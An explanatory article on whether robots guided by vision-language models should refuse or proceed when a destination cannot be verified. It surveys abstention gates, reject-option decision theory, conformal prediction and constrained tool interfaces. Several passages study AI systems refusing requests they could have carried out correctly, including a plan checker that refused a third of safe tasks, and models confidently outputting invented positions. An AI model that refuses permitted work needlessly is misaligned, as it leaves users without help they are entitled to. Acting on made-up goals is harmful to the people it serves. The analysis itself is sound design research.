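# Fail-closed and fail-open design for robot navigation when the goal location is uncertain

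## How a named destination becomes motion, and what fail-open and fail-closed mean

Most mobile robots that carry linen through hospitals, guide visitors round museums or move parts between workstations drive on a map that an installer made beforehand. The older way to direct one is to pick a point or a numbered station from a list. Many newer robots accept a destination in ordinary language, which software must turn into a position. Often a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, does part of this work. It may output a definite position even when nothing in the robot's map or camera record supports one.

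A designer therefore has to decide what the robot does when it cannot confirm a destination. The robot can decline the trip, give the reason and offer places it can confirm, or it can drive to its best guess. Engineers call the first policy fail-closed and the second fail-open. The terms are older than robots, and their exact meaning here depends on where the software checks the destination.

### From the words to the wheels

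When a robot is asked to "take me to the seminar room's printer", its software first links the words to a particular object, place or position on its map, a step called grounding. This requires a semantic map, which stores names and descriptions of objects and places as well as geometry. *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots* (Abaza, Staicu and Doicin, 2026) describes one such system on two wheeled robots. The system's map is a graph of numbered points, called nodes, each with a name and coordinates, together with a list of objects and the node nearest to each. The software first uses fixed rules to match the request to a node name, an object's identifier or attributes, or a class of object. If no rule produces a match, it sends the request, the map data and a camera image to a vision-language model, which returns a node number and a reason.

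ReMEmbR and Meta-Memory search a long video record of places the robot has already seen and output x and y coordinates without using a graph.

Either way, the result is a goal pose, the position and heading that the path planner receives as its destination. Abaza and colleagues use Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots that run ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System). The sample code in Nav2's *ComputePathToPose Action* sets a goal at x = 3.0 and y = 2.0 in the map's coordinates. The goal message in ROS's *NavigateToPose* has fields for the pose and the behaviour tree, the script that orders the robot's tasks, but no field for the name of a place, so the printer is no longer in the data.

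Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes the remaining steps. The planner searches a costmap, a grid whose cells are marked free, occupied or unknown, and computes a path from the robot's current position to the goal pose. The controller follows that path, repeatedly computing the base's next movement from a smaller map updated with live sensor data. The motion path is this whole chain of software, from the proposed goal through the planner to the wheels or legs.

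Once the goal pose is set, the remaining steps are geometric. Nav2's planner can return nine errors: a start or goal outside the map (two errors), a start or goal in an occupied area (two more), no valid path, a timeout, a missing planner, a fault in locating the robot, and an unclassified failure. None of them means that the goal is the wrong place. If a model outputs a made-up position inside a wall, the planner returns an error and the robot stays put. If the position is on open floor in the cafeteria, the planner returns a path and a success code, and the controller steers the robot there around chairs and people.

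Other safeguards at this level have the same limit. An installer can mark keep-out zones that the robot must never enter, which restricts where a wrong trip can end but does not prevent one within the permitted area. Nav2 also has recovery routines, such as clearing false obstacles from the costmap, backing up or, after a total failure, calling an operator. These run when the robot cannot make progress, so they do not stop a robot that is moving normally towards the wrong room. Abaza and colleagues designed their navigation layer to work independently of what the destination means. Their system also checks for the requested object, which is useful, but it does so only after the robot arrives. The log records arrival and this check as separate events, so it can show a completed trip even when the check did not find the object.

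### Four ways a goal can be uncertain

The printer request can fail in four ways, depending on the building.

Suppose the robot's record contains no printer. *SEMANTIC FLIP* (2026), which trains a small add-on network to detect requests that a robot's visual memory cannot support, uses almost the same question as its example of an absent object, since no printer appears in any frame of the campus video. A printer may still exist in a room that the camera never entered, so the robot has enough evidence to reply that its map has no printer, but not that there is none.

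Suppose the seminar room has two printers, or the building has two seminar rooms. The map may be complete and correct, with good evidence for each candidate, but the robot still does not know which one the user meant. It can find out by asking a short question, but better sensors would not help. In the system of Abaza and colleagues, one rule matches a class of object only if the map contains a single suitable example. If there are several, the rule chooses the nearest, but only when the request includes a cue about nearness.

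A third building has one printer on the map, in the right room, but someone moved it last week. This is the hardest of the four cases to catch from the map alone, because the stored entry is unique, definite and matches the words perfectly. Only a fresh observation or a report from a person would show the error, and even a fresh observation may not be enough. When Abaza and colleagues match objects by class, they give surveyed objects precedence over newer detections so that a duplicate detection cannot displace an established object. The reason is sound, but if the printer has moved, the old survey entry outranks the new sighting.

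Finally, the only printer may be in the copy room, in which case the request rests on the false assumption that the seminar room has its own. Unlike in the building with no printer on record, a real object matches part of the request, and software that gives more weight to "printer" than to "seminar room" will find it. The user may well want the copy-room printer, which is a reason for the robot to offer it but only a weak reason to go there without asking.

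All four produce an unverified destination, which is a proposed goal that the robot lacks enough current evidence to confirm as the place requested. A hallucinated goal is a narrower case, in which the model produces a definite goal without support in the map, the memory or the camera images. The moved printer is not a hallucination, since the map did support it once. The distinction matters because checking the model's output against the map guards against hallucinations but will accept every stale entry.

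*SEMANTIC FLIP* reports that ReMEmbR and Meta-Memory produce a coordinate even for queries with no answer. It cites their mean position errors of 28.5 and 21.7 metres on the NaVQA benchmark as a sign that a robot could end up at an essentially arbitrary point. However, NaVQA assumes that every query has a valid answer, so these figures measure how far the systems miss when there is something to find. They do not measure how often a robot would travel to a place other than the one requested, or show what happens when the requested place is missing.

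The right reply also depends on which of the four cases applies. The robot should ask which printer is meant if there are two, look for the printer if it has moved, and suggest an alternative if it is missing. The network in *SEMANTIC FLIP* gives a single score for how well the request and memory match, and the paper lists as a limitation that a refusal cannot be traced to a faulty query or to a missing object.

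### Where the terms come from

The terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" come from equipment that has to end up in some position when it loses power or its control signal. A fail-open valve springs open and a fail-closed valve springs shut. The right choice depends on what is in the pipe, since cooling water should usually keep flowing, while fuel gas should stop. Electric door locks also come in two types. In a power cut, a "fail-safe" lock releases to let people out, while a "fail-secure" lock stays shut to keep people from getting in. On many mechanical railway signals, a counterweight returned the arm to "danger" if the wire broke, so that the fault stopped the trains. In each case, the safe position depends on whether flow or blockage is the greater hazard.

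In computer security, fail-safe defaults were one of eight design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in 1975 for protecting information in computers. The principle, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is that a user has no access until the system finds a condition that grants it. "Fail-safe" therefore means locked for a computer file but unlocked for an office door, which is a good reason to prefer "open" and "closed" when discussing robots. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit to show that one door can have different defaults for different hazards, since it keeps outsiders out at all times and lets insiders leave in an emergency.

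Saltzer and Schroeder argued that access should require explicit permission, partly because this makes mistakes easier to notice. The designers of a large system will overlook some objects. Under this rule, users are refused access to an overlooked object, and somebody soon complains. If access were allowed unless prohibited, the same oversight would let people in, and normal use might never reveal it.

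A navigation system that doesn't check the goal's meaning allows whatever isn't prohibited, so it plans a path to any well-formed pose on free floor. The argument about mistakes carries over fairly well to a robot on an unattended delivery, which can leave a parcel in the wrong room for hours before anyone notices. It is weaker for a robot that guides a person, who will usually see the mistake on arrival. A more basic difference is that an access-control system compares a request with rules that somebody wrote, whereas a check on a destination weighs evidence and can wrongly accept or wrongly refuse. The 1975 paper also recognised that refusal can do harm, and counted denying authorised people the use of a system among the basic kinds of security violation.

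### A gate with three outcomes

An abstention gate is a check between the proposed goal and the planner that either passes the goal on or withholds it. *SEMANTIC FLIP* describes a gate based on a function g, which takes the request Q and the visual memory V and returns a number between 0 and 1. A high number means that the memory does not support the request. The system declines when g(Q, V) exceeds a threshold τ, which the paper sets at 0.5.

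In operation, the gate has a third outcome besides pass and reject, because the function may fail to return a number. The image may be missing, the server may time out, or the model may return text that the software cannot read. A designer can also leave an undecided range on purpose. Abaza and colleagues reuse a remembered destination only if the new request's word overlap with an earlier one scores at least 0.75 and beats the best rival destination's score by at least 0.10. With scores of 0.80 and 0.75, the rule selects neither destination, and the software moves on to its other rules. If every available check ends without a decision, the gate has neither passed nor rejected the goal, and the request is a no-verdict case.

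Access control has long allowed for such cases. In a draft specification from OASIS, a standards body, a decision can be Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. One component makes the decision and another enforces it, and the enforcing component needs its own rule for a missing answer. A "permit-biased" enforcement point lets the request through when it gets no answer, according to OASIS's *Base and Permit-biased PEPs*, a message on a developers' mailing list.

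Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers the same choice as a setting. Its *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes checks that intercept requests to create, change or delete something in the system. A line of configuration determines what happens if the checker is down. The *Admission Webhooks* documentation for KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on, gives "Ignore" as the default in version 2.13, so an unavailable checker does not block requests. An operator who wants the check to be compulsory must change the setting to "Fail".

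A design's default direction is what happens to the robot's goal when the gate gives no verdict. A fail-open design sends the goal to the planner unless the gate rejects it, while a fail-closed design sends it only if the gate passes it.

| Outcome of the gate | Fail-open design | Fail-closed design |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Goal reaches the planner | Goal reaches the planner |
| Reject | Goal withheld | Goal withheld |
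| No verdict | Goal reaches the planner | Goal withheld |

The designs differ only in the bottom row. In an invented example, the gate passes 900 of 1,000 requests, rejects 60 and reaches no verdict on 40, of which 30 have correct goals. The fail-open robot acts on all 40, making 30 useful trips and 10 wrong ones. The fail-closed robot refuses all 40, which avoids the 10 wrong trips but adds 30 false refusals, or refusals of requests it could have carried out correctly. Which design is better depends on how bad a wrong trip is compared with a false refusal. If 20 of the 900 goals that passed were wrong, both robots would make those 20 wrong trips.

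A gate's threshold and its default direction are separate settings, and a safety claim needs to state both. A fail-closed gate isn't necessarily cautious, because with a lax threshold it can still send the robot to many wrong places. A strict gate can also be fail-open, in which case it stops checking whenever its server goes down.

A fail-closed design also needs a gate on every route to the planner. Nav2 accepts goals from any client program through the same interface, so a gate on the voice assistant doesn't check goals from a scheduling program. Saltzer and Schroeder called for every access to be checked, and they were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check because the facts may have changed. A printer's position verified in spring is one such result, since the printer may have been moved.

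### What "closed" means for a machine on a floor

Unlike denying a file request, withholding a goal leaves a heavy robot standing somewhere, so a fail-closed design has to specify the robot's physical state when it fails closed. A robot at its dock can simply stay parked and give a refusal with alternatives, meaning that it declines the trip, explains why, and offers a choice of verified places.

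Refusing a goal is harder to handle when the robot is already moving. Navigation in Nav2 is a long-running task, and withholding a new goal does not by itself cancel the one in progress. The robot may keep driving to its previous destination while its screen shows a refusal. The designer has to specify whether it finishes that trip, stops where it is, or goes to a known waiting place.

A robot that stops on the spot, which is the obvious choice, can block a fire exit, a lift doorway or a corridor used for hospital beds. Some vehicles have caused problems by where they stopped. Parking at the dock and stopping wherever the doubt arose are both fail-closed for the planner, but they pose quite different hazards to people nearby.

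A gate can also block the actions needed to recover from its own failure. iximiuz Labs' *Kubelings*, a training course, recounts an outage in which a compulsory Kubernetes check became unavailable and then blocked the changes needed to restart it. Similarly, a robot's gate that lost its server would withhold every goal, including the trip to the charger. A designer can avoid this by exempting a few fixed positions, such as the dock and a surveyed waiting bay, from the check on meaning. The exemption is defensible only while those positions stay accurate and the routes to them stay clear.

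## The theory of when refusing costs less than guessing

In decision theory, whether a robot should go to a proposed goal or refuse depends on the probability that the goal is right and on how bad a wrong trip would be compared with a false refusal. The calculation is simple, and the main difficulty is estimating that probability reliably.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the proposed goal is the place the user asked for. A wrong trip costs W, a false refusal costs R, and correct outcomes cost nothing. If the robot goes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so going costs (1 − p)W on average. If it refuses, it makes a mistake only when the goal was right, so refusing costs pR on average. Going is cheaper when (1 − p)W < pR, which rearranges to

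p > W / (W + R).

Only the ratio of W to R matters. If a wrong trip is twice as bad as a false refusal (W = 2R), the robot should go when p is above 0.67. If it is 20 times as bad (W = 20R), the threshold rises to 0.95. A robot that is 80% sure where the printer is should therefore set off in the first case and refuse in the second.

The practice of weighing refusal against error comes from character recognition. Chow (1957) treated it as a problem of risk and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for rejecting and the general relation between error and rejection rates. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit the 1970 paper with the usual form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the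 loss from rejecting. Engineers now call this Chow's rule, and call the freedom to abstain a reject option.

Chow's rule applies a penalty R to every refusal, including correct ones. The robot therefore goes when the expected penalty for a wrong guess, (1 − p)W, is less than R, or equivalently when p > 1 − R/W.

| Cost of a wrong trip | Go above this p if only false refusals cost R | Go above this p if every refusal costs R (Chow) |
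|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2R | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10R | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 20R | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two accounts nearly agree when a wrong trip is much worse than a refusal, but differ considerably when it is only slightly worse. Which account fits better depends on what happens after a refusal. If every refused visitor has to find a porter, each refusal takes somebody's time and Chow's account fits. If the refusal correctly tells the visitor that the map has no such place, it may do almost no harm. A designer who wants something in between can give a correct refusal its own penalty C, which moves the threshold to (W − C)/(W − C + R).

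Chow's threshold is zero in the top row because a refusal that costs as much as an error is never worth making. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) accordingly places the cost of a refusal between those of a correct prediction and an error.

The 1970 paper treated all errors as equally bad, but Franc and colleagues note that later work extended the rule to errors of different sizes. Suppose a robot is 90% sure of its goal. If the goal is wrong, the robot may end up in the office next door, with a loss of 2R, or on an isolation ward, with a loss of 20R. It should go if the risk is the office and refuse if the risk is the ward, although its confidence is the same. A single threshold for the whole map will therefore be too strict for some destinations and too lax for others.

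The gate does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system should answer whenever the probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. A gate's probability estimates can therefore be badly wrong and still lead to good decisions, provided that the errors don't put goals on the wrong side of the threshold.

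The robot can also ask the user a question. Suppose asking costs Q whatever the truth, and the answer always settles where the robot should go. The robot should then go without asking if p is above 1 − Q/W, refuse if p is below Q/R, and ask in between. With W = 20R and an invented Q of 0.2R, the limits are 0.99 and 0.20, so asking is best over most of the range, including some cases in which the robot would otherwise have gone. This result depends heavily on Q, which only studies of users can supply. It also depends on the user knowing the answer, and a person who can say which of two printers they meant may not know that somebody moved one last week.

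### The default direction when the gate gives no verdict

The same costs determine whether a gate should fail open or fail closed. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 requests are valid and 100 have no valid destination. The model finds the right goal for all 900 valid requests. For the other 100, it returns no goal in 10 cases and a goal with high confidence in 90, each of which would lead to a wrong trip.

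Now suppose the gate returns no verdict on 10% of each group, or 90 right goals and 9 wrong ones. A fail-open robot acts on all 99. A fail-closed robot refuses all 99, which prevents 9 more wrong trips but adds 90 false refusals. Failing closed reduces the total loss by 9W and increases it by 90R, so it is better only if W exceeds 10R.

If the gate instead gives no verdict on 40% of the wrong goals and still gives none on 10% of the right ones, failing closed prevents 36 wrong trips and causes the same 90 false refusals. Failing closed is then better than failing open when W exceeds 2.5R.

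| Right goals with no verdict | Wrong goals with no verdict | Wrong trips stopped by failing closed | False refusals added | Failing closed pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 90 | W > 10R |
| 10% | 40% | 36 | 90 | W > 2.5R |
| 10% | 90% | 81 | 90 | W > 1.1R |

Whether to fail closed therefore depends on how strongly a missing verdict from the gate correlates with a wrong goal. Among goals with no verdict, failing closed is better when W/R exceeds the ratio of right goals to wrong ones. This is the threshold formula applied to the no-verdict cases as a group. In the top row, 90 of the 99 goals with no verdict are right, so p is 0.91, which is the threshold for W = 10R.

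A server outage unrelated to the request affects right and wrong goals at the same rate, so the undecided requests have the same mix of right and wrong goals as all the others. In the example, holding them is better only if W exceeds 10R. But then a robot without any gate should refuse every request too, since 90 wrong trips would be worse than 900 false refusals. So if the designer would run this robot with no gate at all, failing open during the outage is consistent with that judgement, at least for the same mix of requests and destinations.

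Other reasons for reaching no verdict are more informative. A gate that looks for a stored photograph of the destination will often find none when the model has invented the place. Scores in the undecided range are also likely to be more common among bad goals. These cases should not have the same default as a timeout. Suppose that, of the 36 undecided bad goals in the 40% case, 9 come from timeouts and 27 from missing photographs, while all 90 undecided right goals come from timeouts. If W is 5R, failing closed on all of them saves 180R in wrong trips and adds 90R in false refusals, for a net gain of 90R. Holding only the goals with missing photographs saves 135R and adds no false refusals. The gate can make this distinction only if it records why it reached no verdict instead of returning a bare error.

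Improving the model weakens the case for failing closed. If the model returned no goal for 90 of the 100 requests without a destination, only 10 bad goals would reach the gate. If the gate then gave no verdict on 10% of each group, failing closed would prevent one wrong trip and cause 90 false refusals, so it would be the better default only if W exceeded 90R. The right default may therefore change when the model is replaced, even if the gate stays the same.

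### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks

The threshold formula needs a probability, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to turn raw scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. This avoids relying on the stated confidence directly.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to KnowNo, a system that used language models, chiefly Google's PaLM 2-L. KnowNo chose actions for robot arms and a kitchen robot, not destinations, but the same steps apply to choosing a destination.

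For each instruction, the language model writes four candidate actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the options, labels them with letters and prompts the model to choose the letter of the right one. The probability the model assigns to each letter is that option's score.

The cut-off for these scores comes from a calibration set of 400 scenarios, each with a label for the right option. For every scenario, the researchers record how far the right option's score falls short of 1. If they want success in 85% of tasks, the basic method sets q to the 341st smallest of the 400 shortfalls. The robot then keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, it acts on that option; otherwise it asks a person to choose.

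In one example, a user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The action with the plastic bowl scores 0.44, the one with the metal bowl 0.41, and the others 0.08 or less. Only the first two are above the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. In a seminar room with two printers, the same procedure would leave two possible positions, and the robot would ask which printer the user means.

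The guarantee comes from ranking the shortfalls. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order, so it will exceed the 341st smallest no more than 15% of the time. This is true even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A particular set of 400 could be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off until the promised rate holds with 99% confidence.

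In office kitchen trials with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same model planned correctly in 62% of trials. KnowNo therefore produced about 25 more correct plans per 100 requests, and asked about 2.7 questions for each additional correct plan. A simpler method, which adds options until their scores reach a set total, needed help in 81% of trials to achieve the same plan success rate. When a robot arm had to sort toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%, KnowNo's plans succeeded in 76% of trials, but it asked at least one question in 92% of them.

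With a weaker model, the method had to ask more questions to maintain its success rate. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios, without the physical robot, using GPT-3.5, which scored the options poorly, tending to favour D and E over A and B. Plan success stayed at 87%, but the rate of asking rose to 86%.

The guarantee covers task completion across all requests, including those on which a person helped. It doesn't separately cover the trips the robot makes unaided, which are the ones that matter when the goal is unverified. In the kitchen, KnowNo acted without help in 33 of every 100 trials and failed to reach a correct plan in 13 of every 100. These figures don't show how many of the failures were unaided. If all of them were, the robot would have been wrong in 39% of the trials in which it acted without help.

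### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the calibration scenarios and the later ones to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so its most obvious weakness is a change in the requests. A robot calibrated on requests from office staff may meet visitors who use different names for the rooms, and after a department moves, even the staff's requests will have different correct answers. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the method gives no sign of this.

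KnowNo also assumes that the person's answer is accurate and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The kitchen robot's plans met the target, but it completed the physical task in only 76% of trials.

For navigation, KnowNo's most damaging assumption is that the text given to the language model correctly describes the objects around the robot. Ren and colleagues name this as a main limitation. KnowNo is well suited to asking which of two printers the user means, but poorly suited to noticing that a printer has moved. If the text comes from a map that still shows the printer where it was last week, the model gives only that location a high score, and the robot goes there without asking.

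Adding stale map entries to the calibration set would restore the guarantee in principle, but the scores still wouldn't separate stale entries from current ones. Suppose 10% of requests concern moved objects, and the right option in those cases, "not listed", scores only 0.02. If the allowed failure rate is 15%, the method can fail on all of these requests and still meet its target. If the allowed rate is 5%, the cut-off has to fall to about 0.02, and the robot then asks whenever a rival option scores that much, which may be nearly always.

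### From choosing an action to searching a building

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to navigation. Anushri Dixit worked on both this paper and KnowNo. CPNav has no map. Given a type of object, such as a chair or a bed, it searches an unfamiliar home until it sees one.

At each step, software proposes several collision-free moves, and a vision-language model, GPT-5 Nano, scores how promising each one is. CPNav discards moves that score below a cut-off and takes the best of the rest. If none remain, it goes back to an earlier point with an untried move.

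The calibration has to cover a whole journey, since discarding a single necessary move can lose the route. Chen and colleagues give each path the score of its lowest-scoring move. In each of 500 simulated searches, they look for the successful path with the highest score. They then set the cut-off so that the chosen share of new searches will keep every move on such a path. KnowNo used the same method for tasks with several steps.

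Chen and colleagues set the permitted risk high, at 0.30 in simulation and 0.45 on the physical robot, which guarantees that the good path survives in at least 70% and 55% of searches respectively. The actual success rates were higher. In 200 searches of simulated homes from a set called HM3D, CPNav found the object 86.0% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the version without calibration. In 24 searches of two real flats, it succeeded 20 times (83.3%), compared with 16 (66.7%) without calibration, a gap that chance could easily produce. The cut-off for the physical robot also came from simulated searches, so the 55% guarantee holds only if the real flats resemble the simulated homes in the relevant way.

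Lowering the risk level would make CPNav keep more possible moves, not make it more reluctant to move. In simulation, it already keeps any move that scores 0.06 or more, and a stricter guarantee would lower that cut-off. Conformal prediction limits how often the system discards the right answer, but it doesn't directly limit how many wrong answers stay in the set, so those have to be handled another way. KnowNo hands them to a person, whereas CPNav has the robot physically try them one after another. On HM3D, CPNav travelled 29.2 metres on average, compared with 17.6 metres for STRIVE, a rival search method with a success rate of 82.5%.

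The proof also requires that a path to the object exist, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the flat has no printer. In that case, the robot searches until it runs out of steps or untried moves, or until the model mistakes another object for a printer. CPNav is a method for choosing where to look next and doesn't cover the decision to refuse.

### Verifying a goal and estimating how often goals are right

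KnowNo and CPNav estimate how a source of answers performs over many cases and set a rule that keeps the overall failure rate down, without checking individual goals. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) distinguishes this from verification, in which an independent mechanism tests each output before the robot uses it. A sound verifier blocks every output that violates its requirement, however unreliable the source, while an estimate of reliability can only limit how often violations get through.

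In a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks. A program that encodes the rules of the task can determine whether each plan is valid. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. Of the plans it accepted, 41% were invalid, compared with 45% before the check. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may judge much better. But the example shows that a check can look accurate to people whose valid requests it accepts, while stopping few of the invalid ones.

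A navigation gate can use both verification and estimation. Checking that a proposed node exists in the map, or that its label matches the words of the request, is verification. A model's score for how well the destination fits the request is an estimate. The map lookup verifies only that the node has an entry, so a stale entry still passes.

A lookup also cannot verify which of two printers the user meant. According to Samani and Atkeson, this kind of ambiguity is why KnowNo relies on a calibrated threshold.

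They also warn that models which share training data or context tend to make similar errors. If one model proposes the goal and another approves it after reading the same outdated map, their agreement is weak evidence that the goal is correct.

### "Not on the map" and "not in the building"

A gate needs a rule for what a missing entry means. The closed-world assumption treats any statement not known to be true as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption works well for train timetables, since a train that isn't listed normally doesn't run, but a robot's record of objects is much less complete.

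*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots should use the open-world assumption when they check plans for safety. If a sensor misses an object, a closed-world system treats the object as nonexistent. The paper's system keeps "unknown" as a separate result, next to "safe" and "unsafe", and asks the user for the missing fact. For instance, if it has no information on whether a stove works, it can ask before proceeding, whereas a closed-world planner would reject the plan.

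The open-world assumption also has drawbacks. A system that treats every missing fact as unknown won't reject an action unless a rule forbids it, and Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave. In navigation, the robot can never conclude from its map that a destination does not exist, so it could keep asking about, or searching for, a seminar room that the building has never had.

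A sensible compromise is to make the closed-world assumption, that anything unrecorded doesn't exist, only where the record is complete. If the installer surveyed every room on the third floor, the robot can treat a missing room number there as evidence that the room doesn't exist. It should not do the same for printers, chairs or people. The survey's date also matters, since a complete list of printers from March is out of date after a delivery in April.

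The robot should therefore limit its claim to the map and give the map's date, as in "My map shows no printer in the seminar room, and I last checked it in March". Users who know better then have a reason to correct the robot. If the gate timed out, the robot should say that it could not check, because an unfinished check is not evidence even about the map.

Better wording can lower the cost of a false refusal in the threshold formula, which lets the robot use a stricter threshold. A visitor told that no printer exists may leave, while one told that the map shows no printer can ask at the desk. Wu and colleagues have some indirect evidence that giving reasons helps. In simulated household tasks, their checker ended up refusing 33.0% of safe tasks when it returned a bare rejection to the language model that wrote the plans, and 20.2% when it explained the problem. Neither version carried out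 a hazardous action. However, the explanations went to a model that could revise its plan, and people may respond differently.

### The numbers that have to come from outside

Chow's derivation assumes that the probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. A robot in a building might use a higher threshold for objects than for rooms, since a score of 0.95 for a printer's position is probably too high more often than the same score for a room.

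Measuring the error is slow at the relevant thresholds. An operator needs about 475 trips with known outcomes to test whether goals with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, to within a standard error of one percentage point, and a robot in a new building starts with none.

The costs are no easier to obtain. Franc and colleagues observe that the cost of a rejection is hard to state when it is in different units from the cost of an error. A hospital, for example, would have to compare minutes of a nurse's time with a blood sample left on the wrong ward. They describe two alternatives. The operator can set a maximum error rate among accepted requests and have the system accept as many as it can within that limit, or set the share of requests the system must accept and minimise the errors among them. Both lead to the same form of rule as Chow's, with a cut-off on the expected loss. The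 gate doesn't need to calculate that loss if its score correctly ranks requests by risk. But choosing a limit, such as one wrong trip in 100, still requires a judgement about how bad wrong trips are, and the operator needs data on wrong trips to know whether the robot meets it.

A fail-closed system collects lopsided data on its mistakes. Samani and Atkeson note that a system sees outcomes only for the outputs that it uses or checks. Somebody may report a robot that goes to the wrong room, but when it refuses a trip that would have succeeded, the log contains only a refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to complain when a computer wrongly denied them access, but a visitor who doesn't know the building has no reason to doubt a robot that finds no printer on its map. To estimate how often the robot refuses wrongly, an operator has to check a random sample of the refused goals, by sending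 a person to look or by letting the robot make some of the trips where a mistake would do little harm.

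## System designs that keep an unverified goal from the planner

A rule for when to refuse is useful only if some part of the robot's software can hold back a goal. Several published designs do this, at different points between the language model and the wheels. They are good evidence that such systems can be built, but weaker evidence of how well they work, because most of the papers test only requests that have a right answer.

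### Giving the model no way to state a position

The most direct way to stop a model from sending invented coordinates is to give it no means of sending any. *AnchorVLN* (Vu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts ten software tools between a language model, Claude Opus 5, and a simulated robot vehicle. The tools accept only phrases, such as "the coffee table with the kettle on it", and handles, which are names, such as obj_7, that the software gives to objects it has already recorded. No tool accepts a number, so the model cannot send the robot to specific coordinates.

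A simple trip takes two tool calls. The model first passes a phrase to a tool called ground, which has a vision-language model draw a box around each matching object in the camera image. The software turns the centre of the box into a direction, takes the median laser-scanner reading in that direction as the distance, stores the resulting position and returns a handle. The model then passes the handle to a tool called drive_to, which looks up the stored position. If the model makes up a handle, the lookup fails, because the software recognises only handles it has issued.

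The software gives no distance if the object lies below the scanner's lowest beam, if too few readings come back from that direction, or if the measured distance would imply an implausible size for the object, such as a mug two metres wide. None of these three tests uses the model's confidence in its own answer.

After a failed test, however, the tool withholds the position but still returns a handle marked "unmeasured", and drive_to moves the robot a limited distance in the known direction. Vu and colleagues allow this because a new viewpoint often removes the problem. That is sensible for a robot exploring a flat, where a short move does little harm, but a robot carrying a passenger or a parcel would be starting a trip to an unverified destination.

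Vu and colleagues tested the positions with 45 questions about objects in simulated rooms. The system had to output a box around the right object, and an answer counted as a hit if the box overlapped the true one by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full system scored 10 hits (22%), while the model scored none when it wrote the coordinates itself. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the model gave no size for the object and the software filled in a default cube, which made an overlap less likely. The median position error fell more modestly, from 3.37 to 2.48 metres.

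Another version that kept the measured positions but removed the tools scored 18%, or two fewer hits, a difference that could easily be chance. The restricted interface seems to do little for accuracy, but it completely rules out one kind of error, however often the model would have made it.

The interface still allows a real handle for the wrong object. In one example, the task was to find the table closest to a dish. The version without tools had recorded only 10 objects and chose the only table among them, which was wrong. The full system had recorded 25 objects and chose correctly. A check that the table exists would have passed both answers. Every question had a correct answer somewhere in the room, so the test did not measure how often the system returns a handle when the object is missing.

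An invented handle is also more likely to match a real destination when handles are short. The model in Abaza and colleagues' system returns a node number, so in a building with nodes 1 to 40, an invented "17" would be a valid destination. Long random handles would make such matches very unlikely.

### Separating the proposal from the permission

A second program can also check what the model proposes before the robot acts. *S³-Nav* (Lee and Cho, 2026) does this for a robot that searches simulated homes for targets such as "a chair next to a plant". At each step, a small language model chooses one of four modes (EXPLORE, APPROACH, HOLD or STOP) and, where needed, names a record in the robot's memory. Separate software then checks this provisional choice against the memory and the latest depth readings. In HOLD mode, the robot does not start moving towards a target.

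The strictest check applies to STOP, which ends the search. In a search for a chair next to a plant, the object must be a chair, and the memory must contain a confirmed record that it is next to a plant. A recent depth measurement, not just a remembered position, must also place the robot between 0.5 and 0.9 metres from the chair. Confirmed relations expire after 80 memory updates unless the robot verifies them again. A similar expiry rule would help if somebody had moved a printer the robot was looking for.

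APPROACH requires much less. The robot may drive towards a chair because of an unconfirmed relation, or towards a position that it only remembers. It has to pass the strict check only before reporting success. This makes sense in an unmapped home, where the robot often has to get closer to find out whether the plant is there. A delivery robot with the same rules would drive to the wrong printer before discovering the mistake, although it would not log a completed delivery.

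The check on relations is also loosest for the pair the user asked about. Lee and Cho accept a requested chair and plant as "next to" each other at up to 1.80 metres, but use a limit of 0.75 metres for other pairs. They chose the looser limit to avoid rejecting good pairs because of errors in the estimated positions. But it also makes a false pass more likely for the requested pair, and a false pass there would make the robot stop at the wrong chair.

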